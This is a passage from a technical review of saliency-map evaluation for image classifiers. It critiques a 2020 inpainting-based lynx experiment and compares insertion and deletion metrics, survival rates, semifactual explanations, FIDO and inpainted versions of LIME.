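| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50, MS-COCO | 75.53 | 73.71 | 1.80 | 4.14 | 4.25 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 63.16 | 60.32 | 11.48 | 13.04 | 3.54 |
| VGG16, MS-COCO | 64.64 | 62.88 | 4.49 | 5.00 | 4.25 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 58.72 | 59.47 | 12.23 | 12.66 | 3.13 |
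| Inception V3, MS-COCO | 66.25 | 65.87 | 5.88 | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 67.43 | 65.12 | 6.34 | 10.25 | 4.27 |

Thakur and Fischmeister's 2020 method had the best insertion score in most of the comparisons, though RISE beat it for VGG16 on ImageNet, 59.47 to 58.72. On deletion, it was best for only one of the six pairings of classifier and dataset. Guided Backpropagation was best for four, and Grad-CAM was best for Inception V3 on MS-COCO, with 4.83. These scores contradict Thakur and Fischmeister's statement in their evaluation that the method outperforms the others on both datasets and all three classifiers. In their conclusion, they more carefully claim an advantage in "most of the tested scenarios", which holds for insertion.

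The Guided Backpropagation scores look doubtful. On MS-COCO, the method scores 38.96 for insertion and 4.25 for deletion with both ResNet50 and VGG16. Two different networks are unlikely to match to two decimal places on both measures, so someone probably copied the numbers into the wrong row. The method's strong deletion scores may also mean little, because removing thin, scattered edges can disrupt a classifier without removing the evidence it relies on. That would fit its weak insertion scores.

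The scores also depend on how the tester adds and removes pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues, who popularised both metrics, started insertion from a blurred copy of the image instead of a blank one, and noted that this raised every method's scores. Thakur and Fischmeister write only that they add pixels to "the masked input". If they started from a blank image, that could explain why RISE did so much worse in their test than in its original one.

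Later work has made these metrics look less reliable. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), the result depends on the size of the altered patches, the replacement content and the choice of class. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which the ranking of six saliency methods changed with the replacement value, and calls insertion and deletion unreliable in their current state. The 0.38-point lead for Inception V3 on MS-COCO could easily disappear if one of these choices changed.

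Thakur and Fischmeister's claim that their maps need fewer iterations than RISE is based on randomly selected pictures from a single class, honey bee, each with at least one distracting object.

The last comparison in the 2020 paper measures overlap with a box that a person has drawn around the object. It uses intersection over union, the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size that share 60% of their area would score 43%. The paper calls this the pointing game, but that is the name of a different test, also used by Petsiuk and colleagues, in which a map scores a hit if its most important pixel lies inside the box.

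| Classifier | 2020 method | RISE | Grad-CAM | LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | 79.01% | 74.9% | 69.11% | 57.29% |
| VGG16 | 78.0% | 81.12% | 62.31% | 51.17% |
| Inception V3 | 76.0% | 63.23% | 57.54% | 48.21% |

The text claims an advantage of at least 5% over RISE across the classifiers. For VGG16, RISE is ahead by about three points.

A saliency map can overlap closely with the object without showing what the classifier relied on. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car by the road under it. A map that correctly highlights the road would score badly on overlap. *SVD-Fusion CAM* makes the more general point that annotations record where an object is, not what evidence the model used. If ResNet50 recognised the lynx mainly by its surroundings, a map centred on the animal would score well on overlap but make the generator redraw the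 wrong region.

### Follow-up

No one appears to have published a replication of the lynx experiment or repeated it on a larger set of photographs. In their poster, Thakur and Fischmeister ask whether the accepted variations could help find adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier fail. In the paper, they planned to extend the saliency method to time series and to switch to a conditional GAN, which receives the class as an input, like the generators of Odena and colleagues. They expected this change to produce more realistic regions. But a generator that receives the label "lynx" may draw lynx features even where the surroundings don't suggest them, so the classifier might accept more completions without being any more tolerant of different faces.

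## What does an unchanged prediction show?

If ResNet50 still predicts lynx after the face is inpainted once, this shows only that it classifies that one image as a lynx. A claim about lynx faces in general requires counting how often the prediction changes across many completions and explaining why it otherwise stays the same.

### Two numbers from the same completions

For $k$ completions $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and the target class $c$, the survival rate is

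$$\hat r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{the top class of } x_i \text{ is } c\right],$$

where the bracket counts as one if the statement in it is true and as zero otherwise. The average class probability is

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} P_c(x_i).$$

The survival rate, or the share of completions that keep the predicted class, can fall while the average probability of that class rises. Suppose ResNet50 gives lynx a probability of 0.45 on each of ten completions, and no other class gets more than 0.3. All ten keep the class, so the survival rate is 100% and the average probability is 0.45. On another ten completions, lynx gets 0.9 five times and 0.05 five times, and the last five lose the class. The survival rate falls to 50%, although the average rises to 0.475.

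Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, compare the same two quantities under the names "same-decision probability" and "expected prediction". They keep part of an input fixed and draw the rest from a model of the data. They prefer the average, partly because the same-decision probability treats a prediction that barely passes the threshold like one at 0.99. For a yes-or-no classifier with a decision threshold $T$, they also prove that

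$$\text{same-decision probability} > \frac{\text{expected prediction} - T}{U - T},$$

where $U$ is the highest probability the classifier can give once the fixed part is in place. With $T = 0.5$ and $U = 1$, an average of 0.8 guarantees a survival rate above 60%.

A classifier with 1,000 classes has no fixed threshold, since a class can win with 0.45 or less. But a class with more than 0.5 always wins, so the bound still holds with $T = 0.5$. It guarantees nothing when the average is below 0.5, as in both sets of ten. Nor does it apply to Thakur and Fischmeister's average of 64%, which covers only completions that had already survived. If that average covered all 64 completions, it would guarantee a survival rate of at least 28%.

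The survival rate also has a close counterpart in formal work on explanation. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines a $\delta$-sufficient reason as a set of features that, when held fixed while the others vary at random, keeps the classification the same with probability at least $\delta$. This replaces an older definition that critics considered far too strict because it required the classification never to change. If the true survival rate for the lynx is 75%, the context is a 0.75-sufficient reason for the prediction. The paper also defines a $\delta$-contrastive reason as a set of features that, when varied while the others stay fixed, changes the prediction with probability above $\delta$. At that survival rate, the face is a $\delta$-contrastive reason for any $\delta$ below 0.25.

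In these terms, a high survival rate is evidence about the coat and the background, which were left unchanged. Thakur and Fischmeister instead treat the accepted faces as the explanation.

### Showing only the survivors

A gallery of survivors, like the one in the 2020 paper, is easy to fill. If only one face in ten keeps the class, the probability that 64 draws produce at least one survivor is

$$1 - 0.9^{64} \approx 0.9988.$$

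About 78% of such experiments would produce five or more survivors, enough to fill a row of example pictures. Even if the true survival rate were 1%, the chance of finding at least one would be 47%.

Selection of this kind is hard to detect afterwards. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies it for counterfactuals, which explain a prediction by showing a change to the input that alters it. In one example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher income and two more years of work. The bank doesn't mention that she would also have got it as a man, even though that explanation changes fewer features and the bank claims to prefer explanations with few changes. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the best one by the provider's own criterion.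 They found that even auditors with full access to the procedure often can't detect cherry-picking, because its effect is smaller than the ordinary variation between valid explanations.

Thakur and Fischmeister are open about keeping only the completions that passed. But they don't explain how they chose which of these to print, and they recommend "a carefully chosen value" for the box size after seeing how many completions passed at each size. Hinns and colleagues show how much such freedom matters with an example in which the provider picks an explanation first and then finds a reasonable-looking criterion that ranks it highest. They conclude that reproducible and standardised procedures are a better safeguard than later detection. For the lynx, this would mean fixing the box, the generator, the random seeds and the number of completions before running the classifier.

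A proper report could then be short: 48 of 64 completions kept the class, a survival rate of 75%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 63% to 84%. The Wilson interval contains the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. For an observed rate $\hat r$ among $k$ completions, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat r + \frac{z^2}{2k} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{k} + \frac{z^2}{4k^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{k}}.$$

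If 6 of 8 faces keep the class, the rate is also 75%, but the interval runs from 41% to 93%. If all 64 keep it, the interval runs from 94% to 100%, so a few percent of faces could still lose the class.

The interval covers only the random variation among completions from one generator, for one box in one photograph. A thousand more completions would narrow it but add no information about other lynxes. It would also help to print a random sample of all the completions and list the classes that replaced lynx. An inpainted face that changes the prediction to "cougar" has probably changed less of the evidence than one that changes it to "doormat".

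### Why a class survives

A survival rate of 75% can come from very different classifiers. Thakur and Fischmeister hoped to find invariance, meaning that the classifier ignores the property in which the faces differ. If the 64 faces have muzzles of many shapes and nearly all keep the class, the exact shape of the muzzle probably doesn't matter much. This conclusion covers only properties that vary among the faces. If the generator never produces an upside-down face or a light muzzle, the survival rate doesn't show whether the classifier ignores rotation or muzzle colour.

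The list of classes also affects how much an image can change before the prediction does. ImageNet has one class for lynxes but more than a hundred for breeds of dog. A slightly longer muzzle could change the prediction from one breed to another, but an altered lynx has no other lynx class to be confused with. So a higher rate of unchanged predictions for lynxes than for beagles doesn't show that the classifier uses less facial detail to recognise lynxes.

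The prediction may also stay the same because the remaining context is enough on its own. *Interactive Classification for Deep Learning Interpretation* (Cabrera, Hohman and colleagues, 2018) presents a browser tool that lets users paint objects out of a photograph and see the new classification almost immediately. The tool runs two small classifiers, SqueezeNet and MobileNet, and fills the gaps with classical inpainting algorithms that need no trained generator. For a photograph of a baseball player throwing a ball, the top two classes were "baseball" and "ballplayer". When a user replaced the ball, the glove and the base with brown dirt, the classifier still recognised a baseball player, though the probabilities shifted.

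The filled gaps contained no new ball, glove or base, so something else in the picture kept the prediction unchanged. The player was still there, which makes the result less surprising for "ballplayer" than it would be for "baseball". The dirt may have helped too, since baseball infields are usually made of it. Filling the same gaps with various balls and gloves would probably also have left the prediction unchanged, but that would not have shown that the classifier accepts many kinds of glove.

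Context isn't always enough to preserve a prediction. In another photograph, Cabrera and colleagues replaced the masts of some moored boats with sky, and the top class changed from "dock" to "ocean liner", although the dock was still in the picture.

Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, tested this on a much larger scale. They removed the labelled objects from ImageNet's validation photographs, filled the gaps with an inpainting network called LaMa, and ran ConvNeXt-Base, a more recent classifier, on the edited images. The original prediction often remained for some classes, including snorkel, volleyball, basketball and canoe, but rarely for others, such as Chihuahua, basset and box turtle. Some predictions may have stayed the same because the researchers could remove only objects that the dataset's annotators had marked, so an unmarked second canoe would stay in the picture.

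In a further experiment, Fatima and colleagues avoided part of this problem by keeping the object and changing the background. They shrank each object to a sixteenth of the picture and pasted it into the centre of either its own inpainted background or one from another photograph. ResNet-50 classified 45.8% of the pictures correctly with the original backgrounds and 11.8% with the others. When the object filled a quarter of the picture, the figures were 72.4% and 55.9%. The foreign backgrounds may contain evidence for other classes, which would account for some of the drop. Still, when a salient region is small, the rest of the photograph can easily determine the predicted class without it.

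The predicted class may also stay the same because the inpainting restored the evidence that the box removed, such as the dark muzzle, or because the inpainted region barely differs from the original.

These explanations can all apply to the same photograph. Of 48 inpainted faces that leave the prediction unchanged, some might be near-copies of the original, some might restore the dark muzzle, and for the rest, the coat alone might be enough for the classification. Telling these explanations apart requires additional controls.

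### Who decides that two faces are similar?

Thakur and Fischmeister describe their accepted faces as "contextually similar" to the original but don't define the term. When they shrink the box, they take the growing number of correct classifications as a sign that the faces have become more similar. This is circular. If *similar* means that the classifier gives the same answer, then the survival rate among similar faces is 100% by definition for any classifier, including one that answers "lynx" for every picture.

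The judgment therefore has to come from outside the classifier. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) uses an oracle, such as a human observer. It calls a change semantic if the oracle's answer changes and a nuisance if it stays the same. An ideal classifier would ignore every nuisance and respond to every semantic change. If a semantic change leaves the classifier's answer the same, the paper calls the result an invariance-based adversarial example.

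To find such examples, Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier that can run backwards, so that any set of internal values corresponds to exactly one image. A thousand of these values are the class scores, which alone determine the prediction. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining values from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting pictures look mostly like the second photograph, but the classifier gives them exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gives the first. The classifier was about as accurate as VGG19, an ordinary network, so poor accuracy doesn't explain the result. A gradient-based version of the method had nearly the same effect on ResNet152, a deeper relative of the classifier in the lynx experiment.

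These images were constructed deliberately, and a generator that never sees the classifier's output is much less likely to produce one by chance. But keeping only the inpaintings that leave the prediction unchanged is a weak search for such images. If a few of the 64 faces look nothing like a lynx's and the classifier still labels them as lynx, they go into the gallery as alternative explanations, although they are really errors.

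A high survival rate doesn't necessarily mean the classifier is working well, either. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied networks trained or certified to ignore small changes. They found small changes that led human labellers to assign a different class but left the networks' predictions the same. The defences against oversensitivity had made the networks more prone to this error.

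Human judges also have to be asked whether a completion still shows the original class, because it can look realistic and show something else. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked 220 people to label artificial images from five programs that generate test cases for classifiers. One of these programs, Sinvad, changes the latent code of a generative model, much as the lynx search does. When it started from photographs of the house number 5, people recognised 90% of the resulting images as house numbers but saw a 5 in only 9% of those. Such changes are far more common here than they would be in ordinary inpainting, because the programs look for images that the classifier labels differently from the starting image.

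Riccio and Tonella also tested two automated methods for judging whether an image was valid. On ImageNet, both accepted all 20 of Sinvad's images. The human assessors agreed with each other on only ten of these, and rejected four of those ten.

For the lynx, judges would need to see the new face on its own, because in the full photograph the body and coat would lead most people to say "lynx" whatever the face looked like. The judges would also need to assess the faces without knowing the classifier's prediction. In an invented example, the 48 survivors might then divide as follows.

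| | Classifier keeps lynx | Classifier loses lynx | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People see a lynx's face | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| People see something else | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Total | 48 | 16 | 64 |

The classifier still predicts lynx for 90% of the faces that people accept, which is better evidence of tolerance than the overall 75%. But it also does so for half of the faces that people reject. Those 12 faces can't count as alternative lynx faces, and they suggest that the context was enough for the prediction or that the classifier was responding to something people don't associate with lynxes.

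Asking people a stricter question would produce different numbers. They might accept a face as a lynx's but say it could not belong to this animal at this angle and in this light. Researchers have to choose which kind of similarity they mean before they ask.

### "Even if" explanations

An accepted completion means that even if the face had looked like this, the classifier would still have predicted lynx. Explanations of this form are called semifactuals. Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, trace them through philosophy, psychology and computer science. A typical example is a bank telling a customer that it would still have refused them a loan even if they had earned twice as much.

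Semifactuals affect people differently from counterfactuals. Aryal and Keane describe an experiment by the psychologists McCloy and Byrne in which people read about a man who has an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. People considered his choice more of a cause of the reaction if they read that he would have been fine with a different dessert, and less of one if they read that a banana split would have caused the same reaction.

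The saliency heatmap marks the face as the most important part of the picture. Yet the classifier predicts the same class for several pictures with different reconstructed faces, which suggests that the face hardly mattered. Thakur and Fischmeister use these pictures to argue that a dark patch in the face is essential, but a viewer might reasonably conclude the opposite.

The first semifactuals made deliberately for deep image classifiers appeared in the same year as the lynx experiment. Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, introduced PIECE, a method that pushes an image towards a rival class and stops just before the prediction changes. For a handwritten 9 whose rival is 4, PIECE finds the features inside the classifier that would be unusual in a 4 (probability below 5%). It changes them one at a time to the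 values expected for a 4, starting with the most unusual. A GAN then turns the altered features into an image. The resulting 9 has such an open loop that it looks rather like a 4, but the classifier still classifies it as a 9.

Such a picture is more informative than a random alternative because it shows how far the image can change in a direction that could alter the prediction. The lynx completions are not aimed in any such direction. A random face may be further from the rival class than the original was, in which case an unchanged prediction is unsurprising.

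Kenny and Keane scored semifactuals by the total difference in pixel values from the original, counting larger differences as better. On 60 images of handwritten digits, PIECE did better than two simpler methods, but the semifactuals tended to become less plausible as the distance grew. Pixel distance has the same weakness as Thakur and Fischmeister's colour comparison, though this matters less for white digits on a black background.

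Aryal and Keane list six requirements for a good semifactual and doubt that any existing method meets them all. The accepted lynx faces clearly meet only the first.

| Requirement | Accepted lynx completions |
| --- | --- |
| The input differs and the outcome stays the same | Met, because the method discards every completion that loses the class |
| Few features change, ideally one | Only one region changes, but its shape, colour and markings change together |
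| The change is plausible and stays within the range of real data | Doubtful, given the small GAN, the low resolution and the lack of blending |
| People find it convincing even though it surprises them | Untested; a face that looks like a lynx's is unlikely to surprise anyone |
| It changes people's view of what causes the outcome | Untested |
| It doesn't mislead, for example because other features secretly hold the outcome in place | Not established, because the context or restored evidence may hold the class |

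The last requirement is the hardest to meet with inpainting. Aryal and Keane want the unchanged outcome not to depend on subtle interactions with other variables, but an inpainting model generates the new face to fit the surrounding coat.

### Changes that make no difference at all

A semifactual may bring the input closer to a change of class. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant Irrelevance*, define a stricter kind of explanation, the alterfactual, which changes only features that are irrelevant to the decision and changes them as much as possible. For an input $x$, a classifier $M$ and its decision boundary $B$, the set of inputs where the classifier is undecided, an alterfactual $a$ maximises the distance $d(x, a)$ subject to

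$$M(a) = M(x) \quad \text{and} \quad d(a, B) = d(x, B).$$

Mertes and colleagues trained a GAN to produce alterfactuals for a classifier that tells ankle boots from sneakers. The alterfactuals changed the colour of a shoe or the width of a boot's shaft, while counterfactuals for the same classifier added or removed the shaft. The classifier assigned about 96% of the alterfactuals the same class as the original image. In a user study, alterfactuals helped people understand individual predictions better than counterfactuals did.

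The difference matters when interpreting a survival rate. A very different face that leaves the probability of lynx near the original 62% is a candidate for an alterfactual. One that lowers it to 35% without changing the prediction is only a semifactual, because the classifier responded to the change. Thakur and Fischmeister's average can't distinguish the two cases, because the probabilities for individual faces could be far above or below it.

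As Mertes and colleagues acknowledge, a change can be relevant even if the distance from the decision boundary stays constant. For example, a new face could have less convincing ears but a more convincing muzzle, and the two changes could cancel out.

### Finding what holds the class in place

A semifactual doesn't explain why the outcome stayed the same. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026) presents a method that adds the reason. For example, a customer learns that the bank would still have approved a loan of \$65,000, and that their fair credit score is the reason.

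To find the reason, the method moves in small steps from the original application to the altered one and measures how much each feature contributes to the prediction at every step. As the loan gets larger, the loan amount supports approval less and less. The credit score doesn't change, but its contribution grows and keeps the application approved. The researchers found this offsetting pattern in 89% of roughly 10,000 good semifactuals produced by earlier methods. In a study, 15 participants chose the fuller explanation 69% of the time for approved loans and 80% of the time for refused ones.

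Aryal and Keane tested the method only on tabular data and leave images to future work. For the lynx, the method would ideally produce an explanation such as "even with this face, still a lynx, because of the spotted coat", which would directly identify cases where the context is enough. But a photograph has no ready-made features like a credit score. Gradually blending one face into another would also produce double-exposed faces, and the classifier's response to those might have little to do with either original face. Moving gradually between the two faces' latent codes in the GAN might work better.

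Finding the best semifactual is difficult even in theory. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) note that researchers haven't agreed on a formal definition, and they review how hard the problem is under two common ones. Under the first, the problem is to decide whether an input can change by at least a given amount without changing the outcome. This is NP-complete for ReLU networks, a broad family that includes ResNet50, so probably no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time. Under the second, the problem is to find the smallest set of features that guarantees the outcome whatever values the rest take, which researchers believe is even harder. Most of these results assume features with only a few possible values, and they describe the worst case, so a particular photograph might be easy.

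Estimating a survival rate avoids the problem because it requires only sampling, but sampling may miss the most extreme face that would keep the class. Thakur and Fischmeister call their set of variations "exhaustive", but 64 random starts can't establish that. A face the generator draws once in a thousand attempts would be missing from about 94% of sets of 64, whether or not it keeps the class.

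## How does varying a region differ from removing it?

In Thakur and Fischmeister's test, an inpainting model does well if it draws another believable lynx face. Most researchers who combined inpainting with saliency maps instead wanted to remove evidence and see how far the class probability fell, so for them a good completion contained no trace of the lynx.

| New content in the box | If the aim is to remove the face | If the aim is to vary the face |
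| --- | --- | --- |
| Another lynx's face | Useless, because the evidence is back | What the test needs |
| Grass or rock | What the test needs | Useless, because there is no face to accept or reject |
| A near-copy of the original face | Useless | Useless, because it passes trivially |
| A cougar's face | Removes the lynx evidence but adds evidence for a rival | Useless, because the content has changed class |

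Removal tests and invariance tests also have different likely mistakes. In a removal test, a large drop in probability means that the region mattered. If the generator draws the face back in, the probability stays up and the researcher wrongly concludes that the face was unimportant. In an invariance test, the generator may paint grass where the face was. The survival rate can still be high, and the researcher can mistake this for tolerance of different faces even though none of the completions contained a face.

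Chang and colleagues used a definition of removal that lies between these two aims. They treat the pixels in the region as unobserved and average the classifier's output over everything that could plausibly be there:

$$P(c \mid \text{context}) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat x \sim p_G(\hat x \mid \text{context})}\left[P_c(\text{context}, \hat x)\right],$$

where $p_G$ is the generator's distribution of completions. This is the average class probability over completions, which one could also compute from all 64 lynx faces. It doesn't require the lynx to disappear. A body with a spotted coat nearly always comes with a lynx's head, so most plausible completions contain one and the average stays high. That is the right answer if the question is how much the face told the classifier beyond what the body had already told it. It is the wrong answer if the question is whether the classifier would recognise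 a lynx with no face in view.

Researchers have also judged inpainting models by opposite standards. Chang and colleagues compared ways of filling randomly chosen pixels in 1,000 photographs, and counted a higher probability for the original class as better, since random holes shouldn't destroy the object. Agarwal and Nguyen removed whole birds, and counted it as a failure if a classifier still recognised the birds after inpainting.

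### FIDO

Chang and colleagues' method, FIDO ("fill in the dropout region"), uses a generator while searching for the salient region, whereas Thakur and Fischmeister used one only after they had found the region.

FIDO builds on two definitions by Dabkowski and Gal, which Chang and colleagues call the smallest deletion region and the smallest supporting region. The first is the smallest region whose removal prevents a confident classification, and the second is the smallest region that allows one on its own. The two can be very different. In a photograph of a seal, a few fragments with parts of the face and whiskers were enough for over 90% confidence, although a person would struggle to recognise the animal from them. Preventing the classification required removing a much larger region, because any remaining fragment might have been enough.

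To find either one, FIDO uses a mask $z$ that equals one for each pixel it keeps and zero for each pixel it redraws, the opposite of the bounding box $B$. The altered picture is

$$\phi(x, z) = z \odot x + (1 - z) \odot \hat x,$$

where the generator draws $\hat x$ to fit the kept pixels. The classifier's score is the log odds of the target class, $s = \log P_c - \log(1 - P_c)$, which is 0 at a probability of 50% and about 2.2 at 90%. The two objectives are then to minimise

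$$L_{\text{deletion}} = \mathbb{E}\left[s(\phi(x,z)) + \lambda \lVert 1 - z \rVert_1\right], \qquad L_{\text{support}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-s(\phi(x,z)) + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\right].$$

The deletion loss favours a low score and penalises every redrawn pixel, while the supporting loss favours a high score and penalises every kept pixel. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the value in most of the experiments, keeping 1,000 more pixels is worthwhile only if it raises the log odds by at least 1, for example from a probability of 50% to 73%. The paper prints the two penalties swapped. Given its definition of $z$, the printed deletion loss would favour redrawing the whole picture and the printed supporting loss would favour keeping all of it, so the swap must be a mistake.

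There are far too many masks to try them all. FIDO therefore gives each pixel $u$ its own probability $\theta_u$ of being kept, and treats the mask as a set of independent coin flips, known as Bernoulli variables:

$$q_\theta(z) = \prod_u \theta_u^{z_u}(1-\theta_u)^{1-z_u}.$$

All the probabilities start at 0.5. In each round, the method draws a batch of masks, fills the gaps with the generator, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities to reduce the loss. A coin flip has no gradient, so the search uses a smooth approximation. The search runs for 300 rounds, which take about a minute per photograph on one graphics processor, and the final probabilities are the saliency map. Under the supporting loss, a high $\theta_u$ marks a pixel that the classifier needs.

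The coin flips are there because an inpainting model requires each pixel to be marked as either missing or present. Fong and Vedaldi let mask values lie anywhere between zero and one, which works for blurring, since a pixel can be 40% blurred. Chang and colleagues tried converting these masks to zeros and ones with a threshold before inpainting, but the results depended heavily on the threshold. They measured this with Dabkowski and Gal's saliency metric, which crops the photograph to the salient region, enlarges the crop, and subtracts the log of the class probability from the log of the crop's share of the image. Lower scores are better, and a small crop that still gets a high class probability scores low. On 1,000 photographs, the thresholded masks scored between 0.54 and 1.43, and FIDO scored −0.09.

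Chang and colleagues preferred the supporting loss because the deletion loss produced more artifacts, especially with grey filling. They suspect deletion is too easy. A change can lower the probability of lynx by raising that of any of the 999 other classes, and adversarial examples show that many small, meaningless changes can do this. Raising the probability of one particular class with redrawn pixels is harder. The same asymmetry affects the lynx test. An odd patch of pixels in a completion can make the classifier stop predicting lynx, so a lost class is weak evidence that the new face itself changed the prediction.

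Chang and colleagues' main evaluation used 1,533 randomly selected ImageNet photographs that ResNet had classified correctly. They replaced pixels in order of importance with content from the Contextual Attention GAN, and counted how many it took to produce a given percentage of the drop in log odds caused by replacing the whole picture. FIDO needed fewer pixels than Fong and Vedaldi's method. This comparison favours FIDO to some extent, because the same GAN helped to produce its maps. They acknowledge this, and point out that FIDO maps made with two weaker filling models also beat those made with blur, noise or a constant colour.

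FIDO's maps were poor at locating objects. Across ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, boxes drawn around its salient regions missed the labelled object 57.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for a box placed in the centre of every picture. Chang and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, since FIDO keeps whatever supports the class, including parts of the background. In one photograph of a tench, it highlighted the net around the fish. This would be a problem for reconstruction, because redrawing the net would test whether the classifier accepts other nets rather than other tench.

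### An inpainter inside three older methods

Agarwal and Nguyen left the existing saliency methods largely as they were and changed what goes into the hole. They used DeepFill-v1, which is another name for the Contextual Attention GAN, in three methods:

- The sliding patch is Zeiler and Fergus's moving grey square, here 29 × 29 pixels. In the new version, SP-G, the model redraws the area under the square instead.
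- LIME divides each photograph into about 50 patches here and hides them by greying them out. LIME-G redraws them.
- Meaningful perturbation, or MP, is Fong and Vedaldi's search for the smallest area whose blurring suppresses the class. Agarwal and Nguyen first simplified it. Their MP2 starts with no blur, adds the two mask pixels with the steepest gradients at each step, and stops when the probability reaches chance, 0.1% for ImageNet. MP2-G redraws the area instead of blurring it.

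They tested each version on 2,000 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from Places365, a collection of scenes. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Method | Localisation error, ImageNet | Deletion score, ImageNet | Deletion score, Places365 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sliding patch | 41.9% | 0.1996 | 0.2560 |
| SP-G | 38.95% | 0.1769 | 0.1944 |
| LIME | 28.05% | 0.1355 | 0.1919 |
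| LIME-G | 26.55% | 0.1171 | 0.1582 |
| MP | 29.35% | 0.1654 | 0.2014 |
| MP2 | 24.4% | 0.1530 | 0.1980 |
| MP2-G | 24.03% | 0.1311 | 0.1871 |
| FIDO | 27.9% | 0.1638 | 0.1987 |

Inpainting improved every method on every measure. Agarwal and Nguyen write that MP2-G had the best deletion scores, but in their table LIME-G beats it on both collections. MP2-G does come first in localisation, though inpainting contributed little to that. Simplifying MP cut the error by about five percentage points, and adding the inpainter cut it by another 0.37 points, or about seven photographs in 2,000.

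The clearest evidence for inpainting comes from how the classifier labelled the altered pictures. Agarwal and Nguyen collected 100,000 of them, 500 for each of 200 photographs, and looked at the top class. About 20.5% of LIME's grey-patched pictures were labelled jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood, a frilly grey-brown mushroom. Three classes out of 1,000 would get 0.3% if the labels were evenly spread. The classifier was evidently responding to the pattern of grey patches, whatever the photograph showed. The labels for LIME-G's inpainted pictures were spread almost evenly. The exact percentage may not hold in general, because the 200 photographs weren't a random sample. Half were chosen because inpainting had made LIME's maps much more stable, and half because it had made them less stable.

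A grey square affects the classifier even when it doesn't cover the object. When a 53 × 53 pixel square was outside the object's bounding box, the class probability changed by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 when the inpainting model redrew the same area. Some of the change therefore has nothing to do with the content the square hides, so grey squares are a poor way to measure tolerance as well as importance.

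LIME-G was less stable than LIME mostly on photographs of birds and medium-sized objects, which Agarwal and Nguyen treat as subjects their inpainter handles less well. In such examples, the classifier still gave the redrawn pictures a high probability for the original class, so the linear model had few drops in probability to learn from. For an invariance test, the redrawn pictures that keep the class are the ones worth examining, provided they show a new bird rather than a copy of the original.

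### Whole birds and parts of birds

Agarwal and Nguyen tested whether inpainting removes an object. They cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs with an automatic segmentation model, filled the holes in four ways, and ran the classifier Inception-v3 on the results.

| Filling | Birds still classified correctly |
| --- | --- |
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
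| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

They describe blurred and greyed-out birds as three times more recognisable than inpainted ones. This is true of blur, but the ratio for grey is 1.5. Blurring fails because it leaves too much of the original information in the image. Even when they blurred entire photographs, the average probability of the original class across 2,000 images was 32%.

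By this measure, noise removed more of the evidence than inpainting did, but the result doesn't look like a photograph without a bird. A low score can mean that the evidence is gone or that the noise has pushed the classifier towards something unrelated. The inpainted pictures have less of this problem, so their 8.9% is easier to interpret. It is still about 90 times the rate of random guessing among 1,000 classes. The habitat, the outline of the hole or bits of bird that the segmentation missed could each account for part of it.

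This inpainter would be nearly useless for varying birds, because it mostly painted background where the whole bird had been. But when a box covers only a lynx's face, the neck and body remain in view, and a model trained to extend what surrounds a hole will fill it with more of the animal. The same model can therefore remove the evidence or vary it, depending on how much of the object the hole covers.

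A few pixels at the mask's edge can determine whether inpainting varies a region or removes it. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) replaced DeepFill in LIME-G with LaMa, which is newer and stronger. In one photograph, the mask covered three rose hips but left slivers of them visible at its border, and LaMa used the slivers to redraw all three. When Lindl and colleagues widened the mask to hide the slivers, LaMa filled the hole with background. In another example, the classifier's confidence stayed high with the original mask but fell sharply when they widened it by eight pixels. They treat this widening as an essential part of their method, LILI, but someone who wanted to vary the rose hips rather than remove them would leave the slivers visible.

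Lindl and colleagues also compared the realism of the altered pictures using Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far two sets of images differ in the features that an Inception network computes from them. Lower scores are better. LaMa's pictures scored 6.7, LIME's plain-coloured patches 30.5 and DeepFill's completions 56.5. DeepFill's score is surprising because Agarwal and Nguyen had found its pictures much more natural than flat patches of colour, though Lindl and colleagues used a reimplementation of the model. A low FID shows that the pictures look real, but not whether the object has gone. Lindl and colleagues compared 10,000 photographs with altered versions of the same photographs, so a model that restored every erased object exactly would get an excellent score.

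### The dispute over backgrounds

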